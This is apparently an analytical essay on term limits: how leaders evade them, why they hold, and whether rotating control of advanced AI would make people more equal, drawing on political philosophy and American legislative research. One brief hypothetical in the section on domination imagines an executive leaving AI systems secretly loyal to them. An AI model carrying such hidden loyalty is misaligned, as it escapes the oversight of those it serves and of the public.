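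The study counted a leader as having tried to stay past a term limit if there was a formal step, such as a proposed amendment or a court case, or if the leader had taken concrete steps that caused serious unrest. Trump's early jokes about a third term did not qualify. Frederick Chiluba's campaign in Zambia did, even though he withdrew his bill the day before it was due in parliament.

By this standard there were sixty attempts, six of which would have helped a former or future president instead of the incumbent. Versteeg and colleagues say about a third of leaders tried, although sixty out of 234 is closer to a quarter. Outside the strongest democracies, they put the share at about half. The table sorts the attempts by main method.

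| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder successor | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

Some of these attempts are classed as successes even though the leader did not stay in office. In Senegal, a court agreed that Abdoulaye Wade's first term did not count and let him run again in 2012, but his candidacy angered many voters and he lost.

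### How leaders get past a limit

China's 2018 amendment shows why even a very powerful leader would change a term limit rather than ignore it. Xi Jinping was due to leave the presidency in 2023, but in March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to two to remove the limit. Versteeg and colleagues point out that the Chinese government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it. A breach of a term limit is much harder to disguise, because anyone can count the years a leader has served. The limit had applied only to the state presidency. Xi's more powerful posts, as head of the Communist Party and of the military commission, had no formal limit.

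Presidents who sought bigger changes to term limits were more likely to get them. All sixteen amendments that would have removed the limit entirely passed, while eleven of the fifteen that would have added a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues argue that this is because only presidents sure of winning try to remove the limit. The perfect record may also partly reflect how they classified cases, since it leaves out a failed attempt in Malawi. President Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish the limit there in 2002 and fell three votes short, then tried for one extra term and failed again.

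El Salvador abolished its limit in July 2025, after the period that Versteeg and colleagues studied. President Nayib Bukele's party had replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021, and the new judges allowed him to seek a second consecutive term despite the constitution's ban. He won easily in 2024. The legislature, where his party and its allies held 57 of the 60 seats, then allowed unlimited re-election and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six.

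A leader can also keep the limit and restart the count. Russia's 2020 constitutional amendments made its limit stricter by capping presidents at two terms for life, whereas previously they could return after a gap. But the amendments didn't count the terms Vladimir Putin had already served, so he could run in 2024, which he did, and again in 2030, potentially staying in office until 2036. Russia did this by amendment, whereas the resets in the table came with new constitutions. Few presidents write a new constitution just to stay longer, because the drafters may include provisions the president doesn't want. In Zimbabwe, the new constitution that Robert Mugabe had called for introduced the country's first presidential term limit.

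Courts can remove a term limit for a president who has failed to change it by other means. In 2016, Bolivia's voters narrowly rejected a change that would have let Evo Morales run again. The next year, the country's constitutional tribunal removed the limit anyway. Term limits appeared in four articles of the constitution, but the tribunal held that the drafters had not really wanted them and that they violated a human right to take part in politics. Courts in Nicaragua and Honduras had used similar human rights arguments. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected a right to unlimited re-election in 2021, but by then the presidents of all three countries had run again.

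The placeholder method is much less reliable. It worked for Putin in 2008, when he had to leave the presidency after two consecutive terms. He backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never held elected office, and became prime minister himself, which let him keep control of the government until he took the presidency back in 2012. Lycurgus had kept control of Athens's finances in a similar way. But once a successor takes office, the former leader has few ways to make them obey. A placeholder can also lose the election. In Kenya, Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta in 2002 because he thought he could guide him. Senior members of Moi's party, angry at being passed over, joined the opposition and helped defeat Kenyatta. The only other success in the survey is Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan, who was seriously ill when his son took over and died less than two months later, so his case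 is weak evidence on whether a former leader can control a successor.

A leader who delays an election needs a plausible excuse, usually war or disorder. The delay rarely lasts more than a few years, but José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola, whose term should have ended in 2002, put off the vote until 2012.

Some of these cases may not be evasions. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest treating a term limit as a default rule that applies unless a leader has enough support to change it. On this view, a popular president who wins a fair vote on an amendment has used the constitution as intended. The argument is weaker where the president chose the judges or controls the press, and it does not fit Morales, because voters rejected the change when he asked them.

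### What stopped the others

Fifteen of the forty attempts to amend term limits failed, and Versteeg and colleagues attribute twelve of these failures to unexpected resistance. Four of the presidents involved gave up quickly when they saw how little support they had. The other eight persisted, often by intimidating their opponents.

In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had ruled for 27 years and seemed to have the votes in parliament to extend his rule again. But prominent allies left to form their own party, and in October 2014 tens of thousands of people protested and burned the parliament building. The army then forced him to resign.

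Resistance can also come from a president's own party, as it did in Zambia and Nigeria, where senior politicians stood to gain if the top job became vacant. Mexico's ruling party used that interest to stay united for most of the twentieth century. Because no president could serve twice, ambitious members could stay loyal and hope for a turn, much as Venetian nobles did.

Courts did much less. Only one national court stopped an attempt, when Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Uribe left office even though some reports put his approval at 90%. Courts helped the leader in 30% of the attempts that succeeded. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents should build broad coalitions and protest instead of relying on judges. That may be good advice, but the survey does not establish it, because it does not report how often the attempts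 that succeeded also met large protests. Some did. In Cameroon in 2008, security forces killed dozens of people, and Paul Biya still got his amendment.

### Why people enforce a limit, and why leaders obey it

Soldiers and officials can force a president out by refusing orders, but each of them takes a risk in doing so. Suppose a hundred senior people keep a government running, and a president who overstays will fall if sixty of them refuse to cooperate. If only ten refuse, they lose their jobs or go to prison. Even someone who badly wants the president gone will therefore obey unless they expect roughly sixty others to refuse. The same hundred people, with the same private opinions, might all obey or all refuse, depending on what they expect of each other.

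A term limit can change those expectations by giving everyone the same date and the same test for a breach, which each person knows the others can see too. Political scientists call this a focal point, and it is one reason why a clear number of terms may be easier to defend than a vague ban on abusing power. A focal point also helps to explain why presidents misjudge their chances. People who fear the government hide their views, so a small protest can reveal that far more of them are unhappy than anyone knew.

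The leader has a decision to make as well. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt to stay succeeds, *S* the value to the leader of staying, *F* the value of trying and failing, and *L* the value of leaving on time. Trying makes sense when

*q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × *F* > *L*.

If staying is worth 100, a failed attempt to stay is worth nothing and a comfortable retirement is worth 60, the leader should try to stay only if the chance of success, *q*, is above 60%. If leaving on time probably means prison, and is worth only 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough. A limit is therefore stronger when resistance is more likely, which lowers *q*, or when departure is safer, which raises the value of leaving, *L*. A limit is self-enforcing if it holds because the leader expects to do better by leaving than by trying to stay.

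In *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, Luo (2023) works out when a ruler can credibly promise not to take more power. A term limit is one such promise, though his model covers power sharing in general. In it, a ruler and an opposition divide a steady income, and the opposition sometimes gets a chance to fight for all of it. The ruler's power is *p*, the probability that the ruler would win that fight. When the opposition cannot fight, the ruler may get a chance to raise *p*, up to a maximum set by factors such as geography and military technology.

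An opposition that expects the ruler to grab more power has a reason to attack early. If *p*, the ruler's chance of winning a fight, is 0.5, the opposition can expect about half of all future income from fighting, before counting the cost. If it waits and the ruler raises *p* to 0.8, it can expect only about a fifth. Peace is possible if both sides recognise some lower level of *p* as the ruler's limit, and the opposition would really fight if the ruler went past it. The ruler then stops at that limit out of self-interest.

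Luo finds that such agreements are possible only when the maximum is intermediate. Power sharing fails when the maximum is extremely low, and also when it is extremely high, because the ruler then cannot credibly promise restraint. The high case matters most if advanced AI makes a ruler nearly impossible to defeat. Within the middle range, raising the maximum can make restraint easier, because the opposition's threat to punish a power grab becomes more believable. Even then the agreement is fragile, because if each side suspects the other of preparing to break it, both may act on the suspicion and cause the conflict they feared.

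### How well the theory fits

Malawi fits it closely. Muluzi's second proposal never left committee, even though it was milder than his first. The narrow defeat of the first had shown everyone that he could lose, and eight members of his own party had openly campaigned against him. Businessmen who hoped to win more government contracts under someone else joined the opposition, and parties that had voted for the first bill refused to back the second. Support may have collapsed because views of Muluzi worsened over those months, but a change in what people expected of each other would have had the same effect.

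Niger shows that a court ruling can matter even if it fails at first. In 2009 the constitutional court told President Mamadou Tandja that his plan to stay in office was illegal. He replaced the judges, ruled by decree and won a referendum that the opposition boycotted. Unions and ordinary citizens protested, the West African regional bloc suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. The army removed Tandja in February 2010. Uribe received a similar ruling from his court and obeyed it within days, presumably because he expected other Colombian institutions to side with the judges. The theory's main weakness is that nobody can observe such expectations directly, so it can explain almost any outcome afterwards by supposing that people expected it.

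In Burundi and Bolivia, the army and police determined whether a president facing intense public anger stayed in power. Burundi's constitutional court allowed Pierre Nkurunziza a third term in 2015, reasoning that his first did not count because parliament had chosen him. Deadly protests followed and some officers attempted a coup, but enough of the army stayed loyal for him to keep power. In Bolivia, after a disputed election in 2019, police joined the protests and the head of the army urged President Evo Morales to resign, which he did.

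The evidence on safe departure is thinner. Of the 71 overstayers that Ginsburg and colleagues counted, 20 lost power by irregular means such as a coup, compared with 21 of the 281 who left on time. This danger should deter overstaying, but it may also keep leaders in place, because someone who has already broken the rules has more to fear from a successor. Caesar faced a similar problem before he crossed into Italy. The comparison doesn't show how much of the risk comes from overstaying itself, since leaders who overstay often govern countries where coups are common anyway.

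No study has isolated how many leaders leave because of the limit. Some want to retire, and some would have lost the next election. American presidents kept to the two-term custom for more than a century without a law requiring it, so a written rule is not always the reason leaders leave.

### The conditions a limit needs

Taken together, the theory and the cases suggest that a limit is likely to hold under six conditions.

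1. Everyone can tell when the time is up. A date or a number of terms works, while a promise to leave once the job is finished does not.
2. The person in office cannot benefit from a change to the rule. Bolivia's constitution of 1880 applied any change in the presidential term only to later presidents.
3. The leader depends on people who are able to refuse, including those who control the weapons, and did not personally choose all of them.
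4. Those people expect each other to refuse. It helps if earlier leaders left on time and if ambitious rivals are waiting for the post.
5. Leaving is safe enough that the leader does not have to gamble everything on staying.
6. Power passes to the successor along with the title.

The fifth and sixth conditions can conflict. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) argues that would-be authoritarians are more likely to accept a limit that lets them return later, and that rivals can grow stronger while they are away. On this reasoning, a ban on consecutive terms may protect democracy better than the American lifetime ban. Russia had such a rule in 2008 and Putin obeyed it, but he spent the gap as prime minister, and his rivals gained very little. A cooling-off period covering both posts would have prohibited this, though someone would still have had to enforce it against the most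 powerful politician in the country.

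## Does taking turns in power make people more equal?

Taking turns in power can make people more equal if most of them get a turn and no one has unchecked power over the rest during theirs. No realistic schedule for controlling advanced AI would give most people a turn, so an egalitarian argument for rotating control has to rely on other effects, such as reducing the time people spend under any one person's power.

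### Aristotle on ruling in turn

In the *Politics*, Aristotle explains democratic institutions by what the democrats of his time believed. They valued liberty above everything, and for them it meant both ruling and being ruled in turn and living as one likes. Someone who wants to live as they like would rather have no ruler at all, but a city has to make common decisions, so taking turns is the next best thing. Aristotle connects this idea with short terms, limits on holding the same office again, and choosing officials by lot for posts that need no experience or skill.

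Fritsch (2023), in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, finds similar reasoning in six passages of the *Politics* and restates it for modern democracies. Being free means not living under someone else's rule. If people are equally free, none of them has a better claim to rule than the others. They still need common rules and cannot all hold office at once, so each has to accept that others will or may govern after them. Fritsch adds that the argument works for any group whose members see each other as equals, including a small ruling class. Venetian nobles, for example, could have accepted it while applying it only to other nobles.

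The words "will or may" cover two very different situations. An Athenian citizen had a fair chance of serving on the Council. If a few hundred people hold power over millions, almost everyone only *may* rule. Nobody has a permanent right to office in either case, but in the second, nearly everyone spends their whole life under other people's rule.

### Kolodny's claims against inferiority

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) offers an explanation of why people should mind having a ruler at all. He imagines a state that looks after everyone, shares benefits fairly and uses force only when it is justified. Its subjects can't complain of poverty or assault, yet most people think its power over them still needs a justification. Kolodny concludes that the remaining complaint is about rank, because the state consists of other people who have final and inescapable power over its subjects.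 He therefore thinks each of us has a claim against inferiority. Strictly, this inferiority is to the people who run a state or company, since nobody can rank below the institution itself.

Kolodny takes bondage and caste as the extreme cases. A bondsman has a particular master, while a member of a low caste may have no master but has less power, or gets less respect, than members of the higher caste. Replying to critics in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) describes this as the difference between having power *over* someone and having more power *in comparison with* them. Rotation can reduce one without changing the other. If AI executives swapped posts among themselves, as Venetian nobles did, nobody would stay under the same person for long, but the executives would still be a class above everyone else.

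Many inequalities of power are harmless. Kolodny explains this by tempering factors, which are features of an unequal relation that make it count less, or not at all, as inferiority. A football referee can send a player off, but only during the match and for reasons in the rulebook, and the player can easily escape this power by giving up football. The two may also be equals as neighbours or fellow citizens, which tempers the inequality further.

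State power has few of these features, so Kolodny looks for others that could temper it:

- Officials' power serves impersonal reasons, such as protecting rights, and not their own projects.
- They use no more discretion than those reasons justify.
- Their decisions apply to themselves as well.
- They answer to the citizens, who do not have to answer to them in the same way.
- Everyone under their power has an equal opportunity to influence how they use it.

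Kolodny calls the last of these Equal Influence, and his case for democracy depends largely on it. If the people as a whole control officials, and all citizens have equal influence within that body, then citizens are not below the officials, or are below them to a lesser degree.

Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a largely admiring review of Kolodny's book, points out that Kolodny treats claims against inferiority as basic and does not say which human interest they protect. Someone who rejects this starting point might think that hierarchies are bad only because of their effects, such as oppression or damaged self-respect. That person would support rotation only if it reduced those effects, and would need evidence about particular institutions to judge whether it did.

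### Is Kolodny too dismissive of rotation and the lot?

Kolodny discusses rotation and sortition (choosing officials by lot) only briefly and prefers an elected, representative democracy with limits on inequalities of wealth. Sharp thinks he is too dismissive of them. Rotation shortens the time anyone spends under a particular person's power, and Sharp suggests that both methods could work alongside elections.

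Sharp supports this by arguing that equal influence achieves little on its own. If a million bondsmen vote on their next master, each has an equal say but is still in bondage. He accepts that Kolodny has an answer, because Kolodny requires regular elections and limits on what officials may do as well as equal votes. But if the defence of democracy relies on several factors together, it is hard to see why rotation should not be one of them. Kolodny also accepts that hierarchy comes in degrees, so a measure can be worth having even if it doesn't remove hierarchy entirely.

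Kolodny has a reason to give rotation a limited role, though. *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (Bistagnino, 2025) explains that he thinks the people must control officials in three ways. They must be able to decide who holds office (occupancy control), limit or overrule what officials do (regulative control), and tell officials what to do (directive control). Bistagnino lists term limits, with elections and recalls, under occupancy control. Kolodny thinks occupancy control alone is not enough, because people who can change their rulers but can't direct or restrain them are still subordinate.

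Short terms may still help with the other kinds of control. In a review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) argues that Kolodny's demands seem to require short terms of office, large assemblies and strong norms that officials follow their constituents' instructions. If people can give new instructions only at an election, a long gap between elections leaves officials following old ones. This supports holding frequent elections, but not forcing a popular official to leave.

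Sharp is therefore right about what rotation can add, but he neither shows nor argues that it could replace popular control.

### Trading places over a lifetime

Giving everyone a turn in power may not be enough to make them equals. In *Justice Across Ages* (2021), Juliana Bidadanure develops an example from Dennis McKerlie in which two castes in a feudal society swap positions every twenty years, each dominating the other in turn. By the end of their lives, members of both castes have had the same amount of control over each other, but they have never been equals at any one time. Bidadanure concludes that equal totals over a lifetime are not enough, and that people must also be able to relate as equals during their lives.

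Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen describes a view on which it could be acceptable for two people to take turns as master and servant. You serve me for the first forty years, I serve you for the next forty, and we both know the plan from the beginning. If justice requires only that people relate as equals over their whole lives, this arrangement meets that requirement. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that knowing the plan affects the relationship throughout, since the present master has been a servant or expects to become one.

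*Relational and Distributive Equality* (Cass 2023) rejects the argument that two people who take turns as each other's master are equals because each spends forty years in the role. People who object to hierarchy want relationships without masters, rather than a fair share of mastery, and these two people never have such a relationship.

Cass takes the effect of a known exchange more seriously. A master who expects to become the servant has reason not to abuse the other person, who could later punish him for it. Expecting the exchange also affects how they see each other. The servant can think, "I serve now, but later I will be the master, so neither of us is really the lower kind of person." Cass compares this with a case in which both people lose their memory at every swap and don't know that another is coming. They would spend just as long in each role, but their relationship would be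 worse because neither effect could operate.

Cass considers whether people who are certain to trade places are really master and servant. He suggests that part of what makes someone a master is that the positions do not change. But he thinks one serious inequality remains. If the master is allowed to stop the servant from travelling, or to decide whom the servant may meet, the servant is dominated even if the master never uses that power. The master may hold back for fear of what will happen after the swap, but he still has the power to interfere.

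Cass gives the example of two flatmates who agree to take turns doing all the housework for a year each, because this is more efficient than sharing it every week. One is serving the other at any given time, but neither can control where the other goes or what the other says, and their relationship is otherwise equal. In this case, Cass thinks it makes sense to look at the whole arrangement over time and say that they relate as equals.

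He concludes that some conditions, including freedom from domination and stigma, must hold at every moment, while milder inequalities can be acceptable when seen over a longer period. A similar example about personal autonomy shows why he won't average the basic conditions over time. Suppose zero means a person lacks the basic conditions for running their own life, and five means they have those conditions and extensive opportunities as well. One life scores two in its first half and three in its second, while another scores five and then zero. The totals are the same, but the second person lacks the basic conditions for half their life, and the good half can't make up for that.

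Control of an AI system could resemble either example. If the holder only decides which research project gets spare computing time, a yearly exchange is close to the housework agreement. If the holder can secretly monitor people, cut them off from services they need or direct an automated police force, a yearly exchange is much closer to the castes and would not remove the domination.

### How many people could take a turn with AI?

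Suppose a council of 100 people had full control over the most advanced AI systems, and each member served for one year and could never serve again. Over fifty years, 5,000 people would serve. In a world of eight billion, that is one person in 1.6 million. The actual share would be lower, because many more than eight billion people would be alive at some point during those fifty years.

Shorter terms help less than one might expect.

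| Arrangement over fifty years | People who get a turn | Share of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| One post, five-year terms | 10 | 1 in 800 million |
| 100 seats, one-year terms | 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 100 seats, one-day terms | about 1.8 million | 1 in 4,400 |
| 100 seats, one-hour terms | about 44 million | 1 in 180 |

Even with one-hour terms, which would be too short to do the job, more than 99% of people would never have a turn. To give half the world a one-year term within fifty years, the council would need 80 million seats. Limiting the draw to one country, such as the United States, would raise each American's chance to about one in 68,000 but reduce everyone else's to zero.

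Both of Cass's effects become very weak at this scale. Personal payback depends on power later going to people the holder has wronged. If a council member harmed a million people and the next council were drawn at random from the whole world, the chance that any of the million got a seat would be only about one in eighty. The effect on how people see each other would mostly disappear too. A lottery ticket doesn't make someone feel as rich as a millionaire, and a similarly small chance of a council seat probably wouldn't make them feel equal in rank to a council member.

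Lippert-Rasmussen's example therefore gives almost no support to rotating control of AI. The two people in his example exchange places, but under the council, 5,000 people would each rule for one year and live under other people's rule for the rest of their lives, and almost everyone else would live under it their whole lives.

### What rotation could still do

Rotation has some effects even if not everyone gets a turn. The simplest is that nobody spends long under the same person. On Kolodny's theory this matters in itself, because he objects to being below particular people. If a new council controls AI each year for fifty years, someone living under them is below each member for only a year, rather than below one person for most of their life. They still spend all fifty years under somebody's control, so rotation shortens each person's time in power without making the public any freer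 of power overall.

The value of rotation depends on where power holders go when their terms end. If they return to ordinary life, they have to live with the results of their own decisions, which is the restraint that Virginia's Declaration of Rights relied on. This restraint affects how people act while in power, so it can matter even if few people ever hold power. It is weaker if they leave with enough money or influence to protect themselves from those results. If they move to another controlling post, they remain in the higher group, and the system becomes more like caste.

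*Rotation; The Stabilizer of Random Selection* (2020) quotes Barbara Goodwin's prediction in *Justice by Lottery* (1992) that rotating public offices would undermine existing elites and spread political knowledge more widely. A council that changes completely every year could undermine existing elites if its members come from the whole population, but with only 5,000 former members, it would do little to spread political knowledge.

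Choosing the holders by lottery would also give everyone the same chance. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, explain why this appeals to egalitarians. To win an election, a candidate has to stand out through success, fame, family or wealth, and standing out takes money and time that some people don't have. A lottery removes the advantage of those who have them. Some defenders of lotteries add that winning one, unlike winning an election, does not mark anyone as the better person, so those who lose have no reason to feel inferior.

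But an equal chance of power is different from equal power. If everyone had one ticket in a draw for absolute monarch, one person would still end up ruling the rest. Landa and Pevnick argue that even a fair lottery leaves political inequalities in place, and that nobody can say in general whether lotteries or elections come closer to equality. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, are more favourable to lotteries, but they think lotteries can achieve political equality only if the members rotate and have a limited mandate. An equal chance of power is most valuable when that power is too limited to put the losers at the winner's mercy.

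Rotation can also make it clearer that power belongs to an office and not to the person in it. Bistagnino explains that Kolodny's requirements of impersonal reasons and limited discretion are meant to keep the office and the person separate. A judge may send someone to prison, but the reasons come from the law, and the next judge would have the same authority. Regular handovers remind everyone of this, including the judge. Page and Brin's control of Alphabet is harder to see this way because it comes from shares they personally own.

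Rotation supports the separation between office and person only if there are rules about what the office is for and someone can enforce them. Without these, a council that changes every January can still spend the whole year doing favours for its friends. Rotation is also not the only way to achieve this separation, since a judge who serves for life can apply the law impersonally.

Applying Kolodny's theory to AI raises another difficulty, because many of his tempering factors depend on shared institutions. Americans can vote for the officials who regulate AI companies in the United States, and in principle they are those officials' equals as citizens. People in Kenya or Indonesia may live with the effects of the same systems without a vote, and replacing one American executive with another gives them no more influence. If several developers compete, people there can at least switch to another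 system, which makes each developer's power easier to escape. That tempering factor would disappear if one developer got far enough ahead.

### Is a succession of masters still mastery?

Philosophical republicans are likely to find rotation even less satisfying. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defends their view against Kolodny's criticisms. For Pettit, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices more or less at will, even if they never do. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but decides not to. The worker can speak, but only because the employer allows it. Domination is most serious when it affects the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving and associating with others.

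If the employer retires and a new one takes over with the same powers, the worker still needs permission, though from someone else. The public would be in the same position if a council had unchecked control over AI and its members changed every year. The new members might be kinder than the last ones, or might leave before they could do much harm, but the public would still depend on their goodwill.

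A different account of domination leads to a similar conclusion. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends republicanism with the work of Dorothea Gädeke, who argues that domination lies in social positions that give some people power and deny others equal status. If the position is the problem, putting new people in it doesn't end the domination. Kolodny replies that Gädeke is really describing social hierarchy, his own subject. The two sides disagree about what to call the problem, but on both accounts it matters how a society arranges its positions as well as who occupies them.

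The prospect of payback at the next turn might count as a check on the present holder. Pettit thinks law is not the only thing that can prevent domination, and he allows that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may be enough to stop powerful people from using some of their powers. If the certainty of payback restrained Cass's master as reliably as a law would, it would be less obvious that the master could interfere with impunity. Cass says that the servant would still live under domination, but his example stipulates that the master has permission to interfere, so it doesn't show whether a strong enough deterrent would prevent domination.

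The reply fails for AI anyway, because so few of the people affected would ever be able to retaliate. The example also leaves out that a master who fears the servant's retaliation has a reason never to hand over power, as Caesar may have had.

Pettit and Kolodny disagree most sharply about a benevolent power holder who stays for life. As Pettit reads Kolodny, greater power becomes subordination only if the people involved respond to it in certain ways, such as the stronger person using or welcoming it, or the weaker one acting submissively. Pettit's example is the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had only goodwill towards his wife, Nora, and regretted the power that the law gave him over her, she might no longer be subordinate to him, but she would remain under his domination until the law changed. If Pettit reads Kolodny correctly, Kolodny's objection might not apply to a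 modest and well-meaning founder with permanent control of AI, but Pettit's republican objection still would.

The difference between domination and subordination is clearest when power is secret. An executive might resign on schedule but leave the company's AI systems secretly loyal to them. The people under this power don't feel inferior, because they don't know about it. Pettit can still say that the executive dominates them from that moment, since his account requires the dominator to know about the power but doesn't require the victims to. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, subordination begins only once the people under the power are aware of it.

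Pettit's own remedy is popular control. The people constrain the state through a constitution, choose who serves in government and can challenge its decisions in courts, in the media and on the streets. Such a system is good enough, he proposes, if people who lose from a public decision have good reason to think that it was just tough luck and not the result of anyone's ill will. An AI provider's decision to cut off a hospital might pass this test if it followed a published rule that applied to every hospital and that a court could review. It would fail if a council member made it over a grudge, even if the member had only a week left to serve.

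Republicans can still favour term limits as part of such a system, because limits make entrenchment harder and so may protect the checks that prevent domination. The value of a limit then depends on how well it protects those checks.

### Turns for future generations

Fritsch, writing about climate change, uses the idea of taking turns to explain why democrats should care about people who aren't born yet. He argues that democrats accept that others will govern after them, and since everyone dies, those others include future generations. Democrats therefore owe the next generation a turn with today's institutions. He thinks they would owe others a turn even if they were immortal, but mortality extends the obligation to later generations.

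For Fritsch, a fair turn can mean three things: passing institutions on in at least as good a condition as one received them, making sure they work well for those who come next even if one inherited them damaged, or leaving them flourishing as democratic institutions. Each generation must also enable the next to look after its own successors, because otherwise the next generation hasn't received a working system. On this view, using one's turn to prevent the next is undemocratic, even if one won power fairly.

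The fact that few people can hold office does not weaken this argument in the way it weakens the appeal to personal reciprocity, because a generation can take its turn together by voting and changing laws. If Fritsch is right, the present generation should not let anyone set up control of AI in a way that later generations can't revise.

The argument gives weaker support to rotation among individuals than to rotation among generations. A founder could control AI for forty years and hand it to a child, and power would then have passed to the next generation, but only to one of its members. Fritsch's appeal to equal liberty rules this out for democratic institutions. A private company is not a democratic institution, so extending the appeal to one would first require showing that control of AI has become a form of public rule.

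His account of when people should share by turns also raises the question of whether they should share AI that way. Turns suit things that lose their use when divided, such as a bicycle shared by two children. A trained AI model is different, because its owner can copy it and many people can use it at once. If the aim is equal access, giving more people a copy may work better than passing one copy around, although some models may be too dangerous to distribute widely. Turns make more sense for decisions that only one body can make, such as whether to train a more powerful system or shut down an existing one.

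### Four ways to control an AI system

The views lead to different conclusions about particular arrangements. In the table, "bound" means that enforceable rules limit what the holder may do, and the people affected can direct the holder and challenge decisions on equal terms.

| Who controls the system | Kolodny's view | Republican view |
|---|---|---|
| One well-meaning person for life, unchecked | Inferiority, unless the holder's attitude prevents it | Domination |
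| 100 people drawn by lot each year, unchecked | Less time below each person, but still inferiority | Domination by a changing group |
| One person for many years, bound | Could be acceptable | Could be acceptable |
| 100 people drawn by lot each year, bound | Could be acceptable, with less time below each person | Could be acceptable, and safer if long service weakens the rules |

The two unchecked arrangements would differ little by Lippert-Rasmussen's whole-lives standard, because almost nobody trades places in either. Fritsch's argument counts against any of the four arrangements if the people in charge can prevent the next generation from changing it.

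On both views in the table, limiting a permanent holder's power does more for equality than rotating holders whose power is unlimited. A long-serving official whom courts and voters can stop is therefore preferable to a new ruler with unlimited power every year. Rotation is worth debating once such limits exist, and it then has a modest benefit for equality. It keeps any one person from being above everyone else for long, and if holders are chosen from a wide enough group, it stops them from becoming a separate class.

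## What expertise and accountability are lost when leaders must leave?

Governors and mayors tend to serve the public less well when they cannot run again, and legislatures with term limits lose influence to officials who stay. How much these problems would carry over to advanced AI depends on whether anyone could have refused the departing leader another term, and on who else understands the work.

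### Hamilton's case against term limits

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case against term limits in *Federalist* no. 72, published in March 1788 while the American states were debating the new constitution. He argued that leaders grow wiser with experience, so it makes no sense to dismiss them just when they have acquired it. A ban on re-election would also weaken a president's motive to behave well, since good work could not earn him another term. Even a president who cared mainly about fame might not begin a long and difficult project if he had to leave it, along with his reputation, to a successor who might be incompetent or hostile. A greedy president might take what he could while in office, and an ambitious one might try to keep power by force. Hamilton added that a country might have to change leaders in the middle of a war, and that successors like to prove themselves by undoing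 what their predecessors did.

Supporters of term limits thought a president who could not be re-elected would be more independent. Hamilton doubted this, because a president who must soon return to private life has a reason to avoid making enemies he will then have to face on equal or worse terms.

Hamilton's argument about motive works only if voters can reject a president who disappoints them. His argument about experience doesn't depend on voters, and American states tested a version of it in the 1990s.

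### What American legislatures lost

Twenty-one states limited the terms of their own legislators in the early 1990s, and fifteen still had limits in 2011. The other states had none, so researchers could compare the two groups.

Carey, Niemi and Powell surveyed nearly 3,000 legislators from all fifty states and interviewed 22 legislative leaders for *Term Limits in State Legislatures* (2000). They found that power seemed to be moving from majority party leaders to governors, and possibly to legislative staff. Some of this was anticipation, because the limits had only just begun to remove people. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), by Carey, Niemi and colleagues, used a 2002 survey of all fifty states and concluded that limits had virtually no effect on the types of people who won office. Like their predecessors, the newcomers were mostly career politicians, not the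 ordinary citizens who supporters had hoped would serve briefly and go home.

*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews these surveys along with interviews, case studies and budget records. Niemi had worked on much of this research. Turnover rose steeply in some places. In Michigan, 60% of lower house members were new in 1998, and the share in the upper house later reached 84%. Legislators and other insiders in states with term limits rated governors and civil servants as more influential over policy than insiders in other states did. Inexperienced legislators also supervised government agencies less. In work covered by the review, Thad Kousser and John Straayer examined budgets in selected states and found that legislatures had lost significant independence in budgeting.

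New legislators depended more on lobbyists for information, but term limits ended lobbyists' long relationships with powerful veterans. Newcomers also tended to be more suspicious of lobbyists, who had to work harder to make their case.

Yet Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that limits made laws better or worse. In California, bills became broader and more complex, perhaps because members relied more on expert staff to draft them. The quality of a law is hard to measure, so researchers could have missed a real decline. The evidence on influence also comes largely from insiders' accounts, although the budget records support it. Most likely, the legislatures still had access to enough expertise to do their work, and influence went to the people who had that expertise.

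Some of the experience also stayed in elected politics. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower to the upper house became 150% more frequent between 1994 and 2002. Legislatures also trained their new members, hired more experienced staff and chose future leaders early. Niemi and Rulison expect limits to disrupt governors and mayors less, because executives have large full-time staffs and usually arrive with more political experience. They base this mostly on reasoning, since almost all the research they review covers legislatures.

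### Replacing people who know the work

The West German Greens tried a much faster rotation. When they entered the federal parliament in 1983, their members were supposed to hand over their seats halfway through the four-year term to colleagues lower on the party's list, who worked alongside them until then. The party wanted to avoid creating a class of professional politicians. Most members left in 1985. Petra Kelly, the best known of them, refused, and the party could not force her out because under the German constitution members of parliament are not bound by party instructions.

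The Greens lost experience and public recognition because of the rule. Members had to leave just as they were learning how parliament worked, and some of them quarrelled with the successors waiting in their offices. In 1986 the party lengthened the period to a full four-year term. It dropped rotation in 1991, a few months after the western Greens lost all their seats. Greens who wanted to govern had come to see the rule as an obstacle, though it was probably not the main cause of that defeat, since the party had also misjudged the public mood on German reunification. Joschka Fischer gave up his seat in 1985 and became a minister in the state of Hesse later that year, so the party kept his experience even though its group in the federal parliament lost it.

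Rotation is less disruptive when one specialist replaces another, as in company audits. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over after five years and cannot return to that client's audit for another five. The successor is also a qualified auditor, usually from the same firm, and inherits the files.

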